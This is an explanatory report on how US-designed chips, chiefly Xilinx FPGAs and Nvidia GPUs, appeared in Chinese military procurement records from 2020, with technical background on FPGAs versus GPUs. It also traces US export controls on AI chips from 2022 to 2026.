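# Xilinx FPGAs and other US chips in Chinese military AI procurement

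## What are FPGAs and GPUs, and why would a military buy them?

Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publish many of their purchase notices, and so do the state-owned companies that build Chinese weapons. Some of the notices are for US-designed computer chips, which the buyers order through Chinese intermediaries that buy equipment and resell it to the final user. The chips include field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) from Xilinx and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Most of the early evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used records from 2020 and described the practice in general terms. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) then counted 97 high-end chips in 24 contracts, and nearly all of the chips were US designs.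 These records show orders and contract awards, which don't prove that a chip reached a military user.

### Inside an FPGA

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after it leaves the factory, whereas most chips have fixed circuits. It contains a grid of small logic blocks, wiring between them that the customer can connect in almost any pattern, and input/output cells that link the grid to hardware outside the chip.

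A logic block computes with a lookup table. As *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains, a table with *n* inputs can reproduce any yes-or-no function of those inputs because it stores the answer for every combination. Four inputs have sixteen combinations, so a four-input table needs sixteen bits. A flip-flop, a one-bit memory beside the table, holds the answer until the next tick of the chip's clock. Thousands of these blocks wired together can form an adder, a radio decoder or a whole processor.

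An engineer configures the chip by loading code that describes the connections. *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (Kidd, Lee and Schneier, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, calls this code gateware. Gateware sets up a circuit whose parts all process data at the same time, whereas ordinary software is a list of instructions carried out one after another.

Lookup tables are an inefficient way to multiply, though. The first FPGAs had no other way to do it, and according to *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025), multipliers took up so much of the logic that manufacturers began adding dedicated multipliers in fixed silicon. Engineers call these digital signal processing (DSP) blocks. Signal processing means extracting information from a stream of measurements, such as radar, sonar or radio signals, and it consists largely of multiplying and adding.

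### A radar filter, worked through

A radar sends out a pulse and listens for echoes, which come back faint and mixed with noise. One standard way to find the echoes is to slide a copy of the transmitted pulse along the incoming signal and look for where the two match. *Pulse radar with FPGA range compression* (2018) describes a radar that does this on an FPGA in real time.

Suppose one radar channel produces 200 million samples a second, and the filter has 64 steps (engineers call them taps). For each new sample *x*[*n*], the filter multiplies the latest 64 samples by 64 stored numbers *h* and adds up the products:

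*y*[*n*] = *h*₀*x*[*n*] + *h*₁*x*[*n*−1] + … + *h*₆₃*x*[*n*−63]

Computing 64 terms for each of 200 million samples a second takes 64 × 200 million, or 12.8 billion, multiply-and-add operations a second. On an FPGA, an engineer can give each term its own multiplier and run all 64 at 200 MHz. Every five nanoseconds, a new sample enters, each multiplier does one multiplication, and one finished result comes out. Each result comes out a few clock ticks after its sample because the additions take time, but the circuit keeps up with the incoming samples. Sixteen channels need 16 × 64 = 1,024 multipliers, which together do about 205 billion operations a second.

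That is well within reach of a real part. In May 2020 Xilinx (2020) announced an FPGA for satellites with 2,760 DSP blocks, a peak of 1.6 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second, and 32 fast links that can together carry 400 gigabits a second. The sixteen-channel filter would occupy 37% of the multipliers. At 16 bits a sample, its input would come to about 51 gigabits a second, an eighth of what the links can carry. (The example is a little kind to the chip. Many radars record each sample as a complex number, which can take four ordinary multiplications per tap instead of one. A faster clock wins some of that back, since one multiplier can then serve several taps.)

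Engineers have built filters of this size for radio telescopes, which face a similar problem. *FPGA-based Matched Filter Group Optimisation for SKA Pulsar Search Engine* (2026) reports a fully parallel 64-tap filter running at 233 MHz, and confirms that the number of DSP blocks grows with the number of taps times the number of parallel units. On the same device, the clock dropped to 140 MHz at 256 taps, and compiling a 128-tap design could take ten hours. Testing a change to an FPGA design can therefore take much longer than testing a change to software.

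### Where a GPU does better

A GPU has fixed circuits, with thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same calculation to many pieces of data. Drawing the millions of pixels on a screen requires this kind of calculation, and so do neural networks.

In the radar example, the obstacle for a modern GPU is getting each sample in and out on time, since it can easily handle two hundred billion multiplications a second. Data normally have to travel through a host computer into the GPU's memory, a program has to start, and a scheduler has to divide up the work. *FPGA or GPU?* (Purkayastha, Tharwani and Aggarwal, 2025) attributes the GPU's longer delays to these overheads. The usual remedy is to send data in large batches, so that thousands of items share the same overhead. That works well for a folder of photographs but is awkward for a radar or a jammer, which may have to respond to a pulse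 too quickly to wait for a batch.

The measured gaps can be large. In *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs* (2026), a small neural network took 37 microseconds every time on an FPGA. On a GPU it averaged 626 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 323. At the sampling rate of the radar example, about 125,000 new samples would arrive on each channel during that average delay. The GPU was an old consumer model, and the network was so small that an ordinary processor also beat the GPU, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to larger systems. *Exact Nearest-Neighbor Search on Energy-Efficient FPGA Devices* (2025) tested much stronger hardware on a search task. With small batches, an FPGA card responded 8.1 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU that cost about four times as much.

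Batch size can determine whether an FPGA or a GPU is faster. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (Ertörer and Ünsalan, 2025) reports that a small Xilinx FPGA running a tiny digit-reading network took 17.8 microseconds per image. A GPU took 820 microseconds for a single image, 46 times as long. When the GPU received 10,000 images at once, it took only 0.16 microseconds per image, which made it 111 times faster than the FPGA.

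The FPGA in that test drew 0.6 watts and the GPU drew 70, which makes the FPGA the clear choice for a small drone. But if the GPU drew 70 watts throughout the large batch, both chips used the same amount of energy per image, about 11 microjoules.

FPGAs also perform worse than GPUs on tasks that frequently access external memory. A GPU can switch to other work while it waits for data, whereas an FPGA's pipeline tends to stall. Purkayastha and colleagues cite a heat-simulation benchmark in which 75% of memory accesses stalled the FPGA's pipeline and the chip used only 9% of its memory bandwidth.

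These differences explain why GPUs and FPGAs usually do different jobs in AI. Training a model means running a huge stored dataset through it repeatedly while adjusting its internal numbers. No single image needs an immediate answer, so the data can be processed in large batches, and on a GPU a researcher can change the model by editing a program. CSET's 2020 primer on AI chips assigns GPUs mostly to training and FPGAs mostly to inference, which means using a finished model on new data. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) recommends much the same split. GPUs also suit large-scale image analysis, such as searching a day's satellite pictures for ships. Spotting a ship from a drone with a small battery tends to suit an FPGA better.

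### Why not a purpose-built chip?

A chip designed for one task, called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), is generally faster and more efficient than an FPGA. But it can't be used for anything else, and the design cost is only justified when the buyer needs a great many chips. Militaries often need fewer, since a country might field only dozens or hundreds of a particular radar. Its engineers will also want to change the radar's signal processing when an opponent changes frequencies or jamming methods. With an FPGA, they can do this by loading a new circuit design into equipment already in service.

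FPGAs also have a long production life, five to twenty-five years according to the Atlantic Council study, which lists radar, electronic warfare (jamming and resisting jamming) and secure communications among their main military uses. The US F-35 fighter and Javelin anti-tank missile both contain FPGAs, and 2017 Defense Department slides for a conference of the defence-industry association NDIA state that the department "uses FPGAs heavily in critical systems".

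The PLA has many uses for both kinds of chip. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that its AI purchases were concentrated on intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for unmanned vehicles. About 8% of the AI-related contracts in their sample (29 of 343) concerned information and electronic warfare, and many of those were for jamming or blinding an enemy's sensors. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests from 2023 and 2024 and found the PLA seeking AI for command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

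CSET reasonably counts a high-end FPGA as an "AI chip" because it is useful for machine learning. But the part number in a purchase record alone isn't enough to determine whether the chip was used to run a neural network, filter radar echoes without AI, or build a laboratory prototype. An order for a data-centre GPU is a stronger hint of AI work, though scientists also use those for simulations.

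### Xilinx

Xilinx, based in San Jose, California, describes itself as the inventor of the FPGA. It designed and sold chips but left the manufacturing to other companies. *Silicon Twist* reports that the US-designed chips in its sample were made in Taiwan and South Korea. The American chip company AMD announced an all-stock deal to buy Xilinx in October 2020 and completed it on 14 February 2022 (AMD 2022). Xilinx was therefore still independent at the time of the 2020 purchase records, and engineers and buyers still use the old name.

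China has its own FPGA makers, including Anlogic, Gowin and Pango, which the Atlantic Council study describes as starting at the low end of the market with substantial state support. A PLA laboratory with a working Xilinx design has to weigh the work of switching as well as price and performance. Its engineers built the design with Xilinx's software around the layout of a particular Xilinx chip, so they would have to redo and retest much of it for another brand. Because Xilinx chips also stay in production for many years, a laboratory may have good reason to keep ordering the same American part for a decade.

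### Who buys for the PLA

"The Chinese military" is shorthand for many separate buyers. Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 18,354 public notices of equipment contracts awarded between April and November 2020. The PLA's service branches awarded 3,726 of them, about a fifth. Defence state-owned enterprises, regional theatre commands, and research institutes and academies under the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, awarded the rest. The state-owned enterprises, which include the aerospace group CASC, the aircraft maker AVIC and hundreds of subsidiaries, accounted for most of the total. The academies include the National University of Defense Technology, which trains officers and does weapons research.

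Among the service branches, the Strategic Support Force awarded the most contracts, 1,674, followed by the Navy with 1,102. The force handled space, cyber and information warfare, which helps explain its interest in computing hardware. China has since broken it up, which the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) treats as evidence that the merger of those fields had failed. A unit that made a purchase in 2020 may now sit elsewhere in the hierarchy.

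Many of the sellers are not arms makers, and Chinese policy encourages this. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping urged military-linked state companies to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defence policy. It aims to let the PLA draw on civilian technology and to open defence contracts to civilian bidders, partly so that the old state companies face some competition. Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, but its goals look much the same. Civilian firms and universities do win PLA contracts, but a reseller bidding for a chip order may just want the business, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this participation the policy brought about.

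### Why a chip passes through several hands

Buying chips through an intermediary is not suspicious in itself, because chip designers sell much of their output through distributors. The US military buys that way too. In December 2025 the US Navy asked for quotes on Xilinx's Zynq UltraScale parts and would consider only authorised distributors, according to a copy of the notice on the contracts site SamSearch (2025).

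A distributor may sell chips to a smaller trading company, which sells them to a firm that builds circuit boards or servers, which then sells those to an institute. The chip's designer usually deals with the first company in that chain and may know little about the last. Some Chinese firms specialise in the final step. Fedasiuk and colleagues give the example of Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which in August 2020 won a contract to supply sensor equipment to CASC, then on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. A business directory listed Zhongtian Yonghua as mainly a seller of imported instruments, including those of the US companies Agilent and Fluke. It was not on any US sanctions list, which is one reason a restricted buyer might use such a reseller. More ordinary reasons are that a reseller may hold stock, offer credit and handle paperwork.

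The PLA also buys complete AI systems from Chinese companies and universities that use American chips in their own work. The purchase notice may describe only a server or a drone, so the chip inside it would not appear in a count of chip orders.

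## What do the 2020 purchase records show?

CSET's two studies draw on almost the same set of purchase notices. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the notices for AI equipment and found the chips incidentally. For the later *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu searched specifically for the chips.

### Searching for AI equipment

The first search began with 66,207 notices that PLA units and defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. A unit may publish a notice at each stage of a purchase, when it states what it needs, asks for prices, invites bids and announces a winner. Only 21,086 of the notices announced an equipment contract award, and Fedasiuk and colleagues concentrated on the 18,354 awards that were public and gave details such as the buyer, the budget and the winning company.

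To find the AI purchases among the public awards, the researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "learning". This returned 523 contracts, many of which had nothing to do with AI. For instance, "learning" matched contracts for military education, and "automatic" matched contracts for drilling equipment. The researchers read the names and descriptions and removed 180 contracts, leaving 343, or 1.9% of the public awards. CSET has published the raw award data, so others can repeat the exercise.

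The definition of AI was broad and included off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution. Most contracts were small by military standards. The 205 that listed a price averaged about $240,000, and the cheapest was a $1,300 alarm system.

None of the 14 search terms was the name of a chip, so a contract called "FPGA development board" would not have matched. The 343 contracts are therefore a poor guide to how many chips the PLA was ordering. Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that computing hardware was not their original focus, but report that "further investigation" turned up "myriad contracts" for US-designed chips useful for training machine learning systems. They say PLA units and defence companies were buying systems that used Nvidia and Xilinx processors, and sometimes bought the processors themselves through intermediaries. They give no count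 of these purchases and refer readers to a study that was still in preparation.

*Harnessed Lightning* reports that 331 of the 343 contracts named a winner, and that these contracts went to 273 different organisations. Private companies made up 166 of these suppliers. Most of the private companies had fewer than 50 employees, and two-thirds had been founded since 2010. Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8%, faced restrictions under any of three US lists: the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive specified US technology only under licence; a Treasury list that restricts investment; and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies.

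In November 2020 a Strategic Support Force unit ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech, which also advertised speech recognition software for translating foreign languages into Chinese. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the company's products used Nvidia processors, including the Tesla P40, a data-centre GPU. This is good evidence that a PLA supplier relied on Nvidia, but weaker evidence about what the unit received, since it ordered a text processing system and not the P40 itself.

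Zhongtian Yonghua, the reseller that won the CASC sensor contract, is an example of the resale route, but the contract didn't involve chips. The researchers couldn't tell which CASC institute had bought the sensors. Their other examples of contractors with access to American technology have even less to do with buying chips. The AI company 4Paradigm did database research with Intel, and the ship-tracking company Elane used data from the US operator Orbcomm's satellites.

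### Searching for chips

*Silicon Twist* appeared in June 2022 and supplied the missing count. According to Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army Warns Report*, the researchers started with 66,321 notices, of which 21,088 concerned equipment contracts. These totals are slightly higher than those in *Harnessed Lightning*, but not enough to matter. This time the researchers searched for hardware terms such as "processor" and "GPU", which left 323 contracts. Only 24 of those explicitly mentioned a GPU, an FPGA or a purpose-built chip useful for AI.

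That is about one equipment contract in 880, which makes "myriad" seem exaggerated. Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, another American maker of FPGAs, designed nearly all of the 97 chips CSET identified in the 24 contracts. Most of the purchases were for GPUs. According to Zafar, 11 contracts named a specific product, and most of those also gave a quantity. Nvidia and Xilinx accounted for the majority, and one contract was for four Intel processors. The other 13 contracts were less specific, so the count of 97 may omit some chips even from the contracts CSET found.

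Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* gives 97 as the number of purchase records, but 97 is the number of chips.

Seven Chinese companies won the orders. The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military is Buying American AI Chips* (2022) places them in Beijing, Tianjin, Zhengzhou, Hangzhou and Xi'an, and links them to the Academy of Military Sciences, CASC and the Strategic Support Force, among others. None of the seven was on the Entity List or the Military End User List, a separate Commerce Department list of military buyers. CSET concluded that the chips probably didn't need an export licence.

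The absence of listed companies among the seven chip suppliers is only weak evidence that the PLA deliberately chose unlisted ones, because the sample is so small. *Harnessed Lightning* reports that 8% of the PLA's AI suppliers were on a US list of some kind. If the same rate applied to chip suppliers, a random group of seven would contain no listed company about 55% of the time. The PLA may well have picked these sellers simply because they sold chips.

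### No orders for Chinese AI chips

CSET's researchers also looked for orders of high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, including Sugon, Sunway, Hygon, Phytium and Huawei's HiSilicon, but reported finding none.

This fits a 2018 paper cited by Fedasiuk and colleagues, in which researchers from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology estimated that the country imported more than 90% of its high-end chips. A PLA laboratory that wanted a fast GPU in 2020 had little reason to consider suppliers other than Nvidia.

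The PLA could still have used Chinese chips even though CSET found no orders for them. One tender in *Harnessed Lightning* concerned an "intelligent co-processor accelerator card" and testing on Shenwei, the Chinese processor family used in the Sunway supercomputers. The tender doesn't contradict CSET's finding, because it was not an award for a high-end AI chip, but it shows that at least one military buyer was working with Chinese processors. Other buyers could have received Chinese chips inside finished servers, or directly from a state-owned manufacturer without a public notice.

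### Two sellers

In April 2020 Sitonholy, a Tianjin company, won a contract to supply Nvidia Titan V GPUs to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Nvidia listed Sitonholy as a partner, and the company described itself as an "elite-level" partner and an authorised distributor of Nvidia products in China. According to The Epoch Times, its customers also included 80% of the Chinese universities working on AI.

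Nvidia could approve of such a distributor without knowing that it sold to a military academy, so the award alone doesn't show whether Nvidia knew about this sale.

Beijing Hengsheng Technology looks more suspicious. In August 2020 it won a contract to supply a CASC subsidiary with Nvidia TX1 and Xilinx Virtex-7 processors. It advertised itself as a specialist in smart processors and high-performance computing. CSET suspected it was a front company because the two contact email addresses in its public financial records also belonged to dozens of other technology consultancies in Beijing.

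A front company might have records like these, but so might an ordinary small business. Small companies often pay an agent to handle their registration and annual filings, and an agent may enter the same email address for every client. The shared addresses are a good reason to investigate further, but to determine whether the company was a front, an investigator would want to know who owned it, whether it had staff and other customers, and where it got its chips.

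The Beijing Hengsheng contract is also the best-documented Xilinx order from 2020. The details come from The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, but it was summarising CSET's study. Zafar's separate account of the study matches the newspaper's on the company and the email addresses. The newspaper doesn't give the number of Virtex-7 chips, the exact model or the name of the CASC subsidiary.

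### How much is missing?

About a quarter of the notices in *Harnessed Lightning* were classified, with 14,024 marked confidential and 2,270 marked secret. The researchers had only the titles of these notices, not the details they used to study the public ones. Classification was much more common early in the buying process. More than half of the notices stating a military requirement were classified, compared with 12% of award notices.

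*Harnessed Lightning* counts 2,513 classified awards. Zafar gives the figure in *Silicon Twist* as close to 2,000. If classified awards mentioned AI chips as often as public ones did, they would add only about three contracts to CSET's 24. But there is little reason to expect the rates to match, because Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's most expensive AI projects are probably classified, and those are the projects most likely to need a lot of computing power.

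The count also leaves out the chips inside finished systems, such as the one from Glaucus-Tech. This gap is probably larger, and the uncounted chips could easily outnumber the counted ones. If one in ten of the 343 AI contracts (a made-up rate) included a server with eight US-designed GPUs, a common configuration, those 34 servers would contain 272 GPUs, nearly three times the number of chips in CSET's whole count.

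The records could also overstate what the PLA received, because some of the chip orders may have fallen through. The *Harnessed Lightning* dataset includes 2,845 notices that modified or annulled earlier ones. Zafar reports that CSET could not determine whether the chips reached the PLA, although it judged the suppliers fully capable of delivering them. CSET's own short summary of the study is less careful, referring to "97 AI chips sold to the Chinese military" and describing the cases as proof that the military gains access to chips through intermediaries.

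Most of the orders were probably filled. Signed contracts usually are, and the Titan V was an ordinary commercial product that an authorised Nvidia distributor could easily have obtained. However, the public records contain no delivery receipts to confirm this.

Even if every chip arrived, 97 is very few. CSET estimated that China bought $2.5 billion to $5 billion worth of AI chips in 2021. At a generous $10,000 apiece, 97 chips would cost less than $1 million, about 0.04% of the lower estimate. Training one of the largest AI models of 2020 took thousands of GPUs, so 97 mixed chips would not have been enough.

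The small number of chips in the records matters less for FPGAs than for GPUs, because a laboratory designing a radar or a satellite payload may need only a few FPGAs to build and test a prototype. Ten FPGAs could matter a good deal to a weapons programme, while ten GPUs would make little difference to training large models. For both kinds of chip, the records are much better evidence of how the PLA bought them than of how many it had.

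### What were the Xilinx chips for?

The published details of the Beijing Hengsheng order don't show what CASC's subsidiary wanted the chips for. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that PLA contract notices contain very little about a product's technical specifications or intended use. The idea that the Virtex-7 chips were for signal processing is therefore an inference from what FPGAs do well.

The inference is reasonable, and the choice of chips supports it. Manufacturers label generations of chip technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The CSET researchers considered only chips of 12 nanometres or below suitable for cutting-edge neural networks. The 12-nanometre Titan V just qualifies. The Virtex-7 is a 28-nanometre chip from a family that Xilinx introduced in 2010, and the TX1 is a 20-nanometre module that Nvidia designed for robots and drones. Neither would have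 been a sensible purchase in 2020 for training a large model.

The Virtex-7 was still a capable signal processor. Even the smallest Virtex-7 has about 1,100 DSP blocks, slightly more than the 1,024 multipliers that the sixteen-channel radar filter needs. An engineer could also use the two products together, with the FPGA cleaning up sensor data and the TX1 running a small neural network to recognise objects in it. This combination would suit a drone or a satellite. But the subsidiary could equally have ordered the chips for two unrelated projects, or to replace parts in existing equipment.

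The PLA bought signal processing equipment in 2020. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the Navy Submarine Academy awarded several contracts for adaptive beamforming, a way of combining the signals from many sensors so that interference cancels out. Other units ordered systems for jamming and for separating signals from multiple sources. In September a Ground Force unit awarded a $160,000 contract for a "microwave reconnaissance jamming drone" to Xi'an Ruiweishen Electronic Technology, which had won a state award in 2013 for a high-performance digital signal processing platform. FPGAs are well suited to all of this work, but *Harnessed Lightning* doesn't identify the chips in any of these systems. They could have used Xilinx parts, other FPGAs or ordinary processors.

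Technical papers can show how some chips were used, because engineers often name their hardware. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes a 2024 paper on Nvidia's TX2i, a later relative of the TX1 in the Beijing Hengsheng order. Engineers from the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute and Dalian University of Technology used the module to run airflow calculations for a scramjet, a type of engine for hypersonic flight. Calculations that had taken seconds took 25 milliseconds, fast enough to help adjust the fuel supply and detect faults while the engine was running. A paper by a PLA laboratory that named a Xilinx chip could likewise show how the chip was used, but a researcher would still need a purchase record or an invoice to learn how the laboratory had obtained it.

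## Were the purchases legal, and how did US export rules change?

The 2020 orders probably broke no US export law. In *Silicon Twist*, CSET judged that likely none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other government. In 2022, the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all buyers in China, and in 2026 it began to license some of them again. Many FPGAs, including some that could run a radar, still need no licence for sale to an ordinary Chinese customer.

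### Why the chips needed no licence

In 2020, US chip controls depended mostly on who the buyer was. The first Trump administration had expanded the controls mainly by adding companies such as Huawei to the Entity List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Unlisted companies could buy most commercial chips freely, and none of the seven sellers in CSET's sample was listed.

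Most of the orders were for GPUs, which CSET notes "are not a controlled commodity". Some FPGAs needed a licence under lists that the United States and its allies had agreed on. Apart from the controls on those FPGAs, no country other than the United States specifically regulated chip exports to China.

The United States also had a military end-user rule, which required a licence to send certain goods to the Chinese military. But the rule didn't apply to chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States, even if an American company had designed them. A GPU could go from a factory in Taiwan to a distributor in Tianjin and on to a PLA academy without coming under the rule.

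### CSET's four options

One of the four responses *Silicon Twist* considered was to put more of the PLA's suppliers on the Entity List. CSET doubted that this would achieve much, because the PLA also gets US chips inside finished systems from universities and private companies. Restrictions on the PLA and the big state-owned companies would not cover those suppliers. Even a listed buyer may find a way around the rules. The National University of Defense Technology kept building world-leading supercomputers with banned Intel processors after the US government restricted it, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

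Another option was to pursue the intermediaries. CSET compared this to "whack-a-mole" because there are many possible sellers, and another can step in when one is shut out. Defense One reported from the study that chips are also hard to track in transit because they have no easily observable signature, and that new controls would probably fail unless the government also hired more investigators.

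A full embargo on high-end chips would make the buyer's identity irrelevant, but CSET objected to the cost. China accounted for about 25% of the world's AI chip consumption, so US designers would lose billions of dollars a year, with "potentially catastrophic consequences" for the industry. Taiwan and South Korea would also be very hard to persuade to join.

CSET preferred controls that were based on a chip's technical characteristics and agreed with those two governments. The Commerce Department would identify which types of chip matter for training AI, and the manufacturing countries would screen buyers before export. This would close the gap for chips made abroad while allowing civilian sales to continue. But screeners would still have to distinguish civilian buyers from PLA resellers, which was part of the problem CSET saw in the first option. CSET said there were too many unknowns for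 a confident answer, even on whether the United States should try to limit the PLA's access.

### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's export control office announced a rule that did depend on the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for China if a chip met two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power:

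score = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The first test multiplies speed by bit length because a chip can usually do more operations a second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 peaks at 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992 either way (624 × 8 or 312 × 16). Its data rate is 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both tests.

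The rule explicitly covers field-programmable chips, but its threshold is far above what most FPGAs can do. Xilinx rated its 2020 satellite FPGA at 5.7 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 46, or 1% of the threshold. The chip's links carry only 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, or 100 in total.

The bureau justified the rule partly by citing the PLA's use of advanced computing for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, but the rule did not cover many of the chips most useful to radar engineers.

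For chips above the threshold, the rule applied to civilian and military buyers alike, and most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. It also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so shipping from Taiwan no longer avoided the licence requirement. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, it widened the range of foreign-made goods that needed a licence. CSIS argued that the Biden administration had essentially given up on separating China's military from its commercial buyers.

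The rule looks a lot like CSET's preferred option, but no official document appears to credit CSET's work. The bureau justified the rule by citing a 2021 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies and its own earlier Entity List decisions. Officials may well have started on the rule before *Silicon Twist* appeared, since it came less than four months after the study and the bureau said it followed "extensive" government consideration. The rule also departed significantly from CSET's advice, because Washington acted alone and, for the most powerful chips, imposed something close to the embargo that CSET had warned against.

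### Why the A800 escaped only once

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing score, 4,992, but CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that Nvidia cut its data rate to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 didn't need a licence because the rule only covered chips that met both tests.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-rate test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, required a licence for any chip that scored 4,800 or more, including the A800. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip designers that if they worked around a limit, she would "control it the very next day".

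The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. A chip that scored at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily describes a second tier for chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

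| Chip | Score | Data rate (gigabytes a second) | Caught in 2022? | Caught in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia Titan V | about 1,760 | about 32 | No | No |
| Xilinx satellite FPGA | about 46 | about 100 | No | No |

The Titan V is the GPU in Sitonholy's 2020 contract with the Academy of Military Sciences. Its score is above 1,600, but because the chip is large, its density is about 2.2, which is too low for the 2023 rule. So neither rule's performance limits would have stopped that order. The rules targeted newer chips that are much better for training large models.

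The bureau also extended the licence requirement to many other countries because it feared they would pass chips on to China. Companies with headquarters in China now needed a licence wherever they were, so they couldn't avoid the rule by building data centres abroad.

### Which FPGAs can still go to China?

The US required a licence to export large FPGAs to China long before 2022, based on criteria unrelated to AI. The Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive goods, covers FPGAs that have more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or serial links with a combined one-way data rate of 500 gigabits a second or more. These limits make some sense for military equipment, because a radar with many antenna elements has to get a lot of data into the chip at once.

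Chips can also be controlled for radiation tolerance, because satellites and nuclear weapons need chips that keep working under radiation. The controls generally apply to chips that can withstand a total dose of 5,000 gray, but the threshold is 1,000 gray for some spacecraft parts that also resist damage from single particles. Xilinx advertised its satellite FPGA as radiation tolerant in every orbit, so the chip is much more likely to be restricted for its radiation tolerance than for its score of 46.

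An FPGA below all these limits can generally be sold to a civilian buyer in China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts FPGAs with 200 to 700 inputs and outputs in a lightly controlled category that by itself requires a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. A sale to a company on the Entity List would still need a licence, and a shipment from the United States to a Chinese military user could also need one.

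Some models in the Virtex-7 family, which appears in Beijing Hengsheng's 2020 contract, would need a licence and others would not. By Xilinx's specifications, the smallest model, which could run the sixteen-channel radar filter, has exactly 700 inputs and outputs, and its links carry about 370 gigabits a second, so it is within both limits. The largest model has 1,200 inputs and outputs and would need a licence. Since the model in the contract is unknown, this order is the most likely exception to CSET's judgement that none of the chips needed a licence.

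### From the H20 to the H200

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It scores about 2,370 on the rule's performance measure, just below the 2,400 threshold for the second tier for chips of its density. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argued that exports would still be illegal because Chinese companies would put the chips in supercomputers, a use that a separate rule restricted. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for H20 exports in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

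Trump went further after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, saying he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the exporter must certify that the sale won't materially delay US orders or take manufacturing capacity away from US customers. Total shipments to China can't exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to US users. The licence holder must also identify the downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that the exporter must certify that prohibited users,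 including military-linked ones, won't have access to the chips. The terms also include a third-party review and a 25% tariff.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the volume cap would allow about 890,000 GPUs. The bureau approved nearly that many, licensing more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approved buyers include companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That list doesn't ban chip exports, but approving companies on it casts doubt on the promise to exclude military-linked users. The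 bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The committee's records use the label "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries were slow. In July, Li (2026) still described them as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing had its own import licences, and James (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

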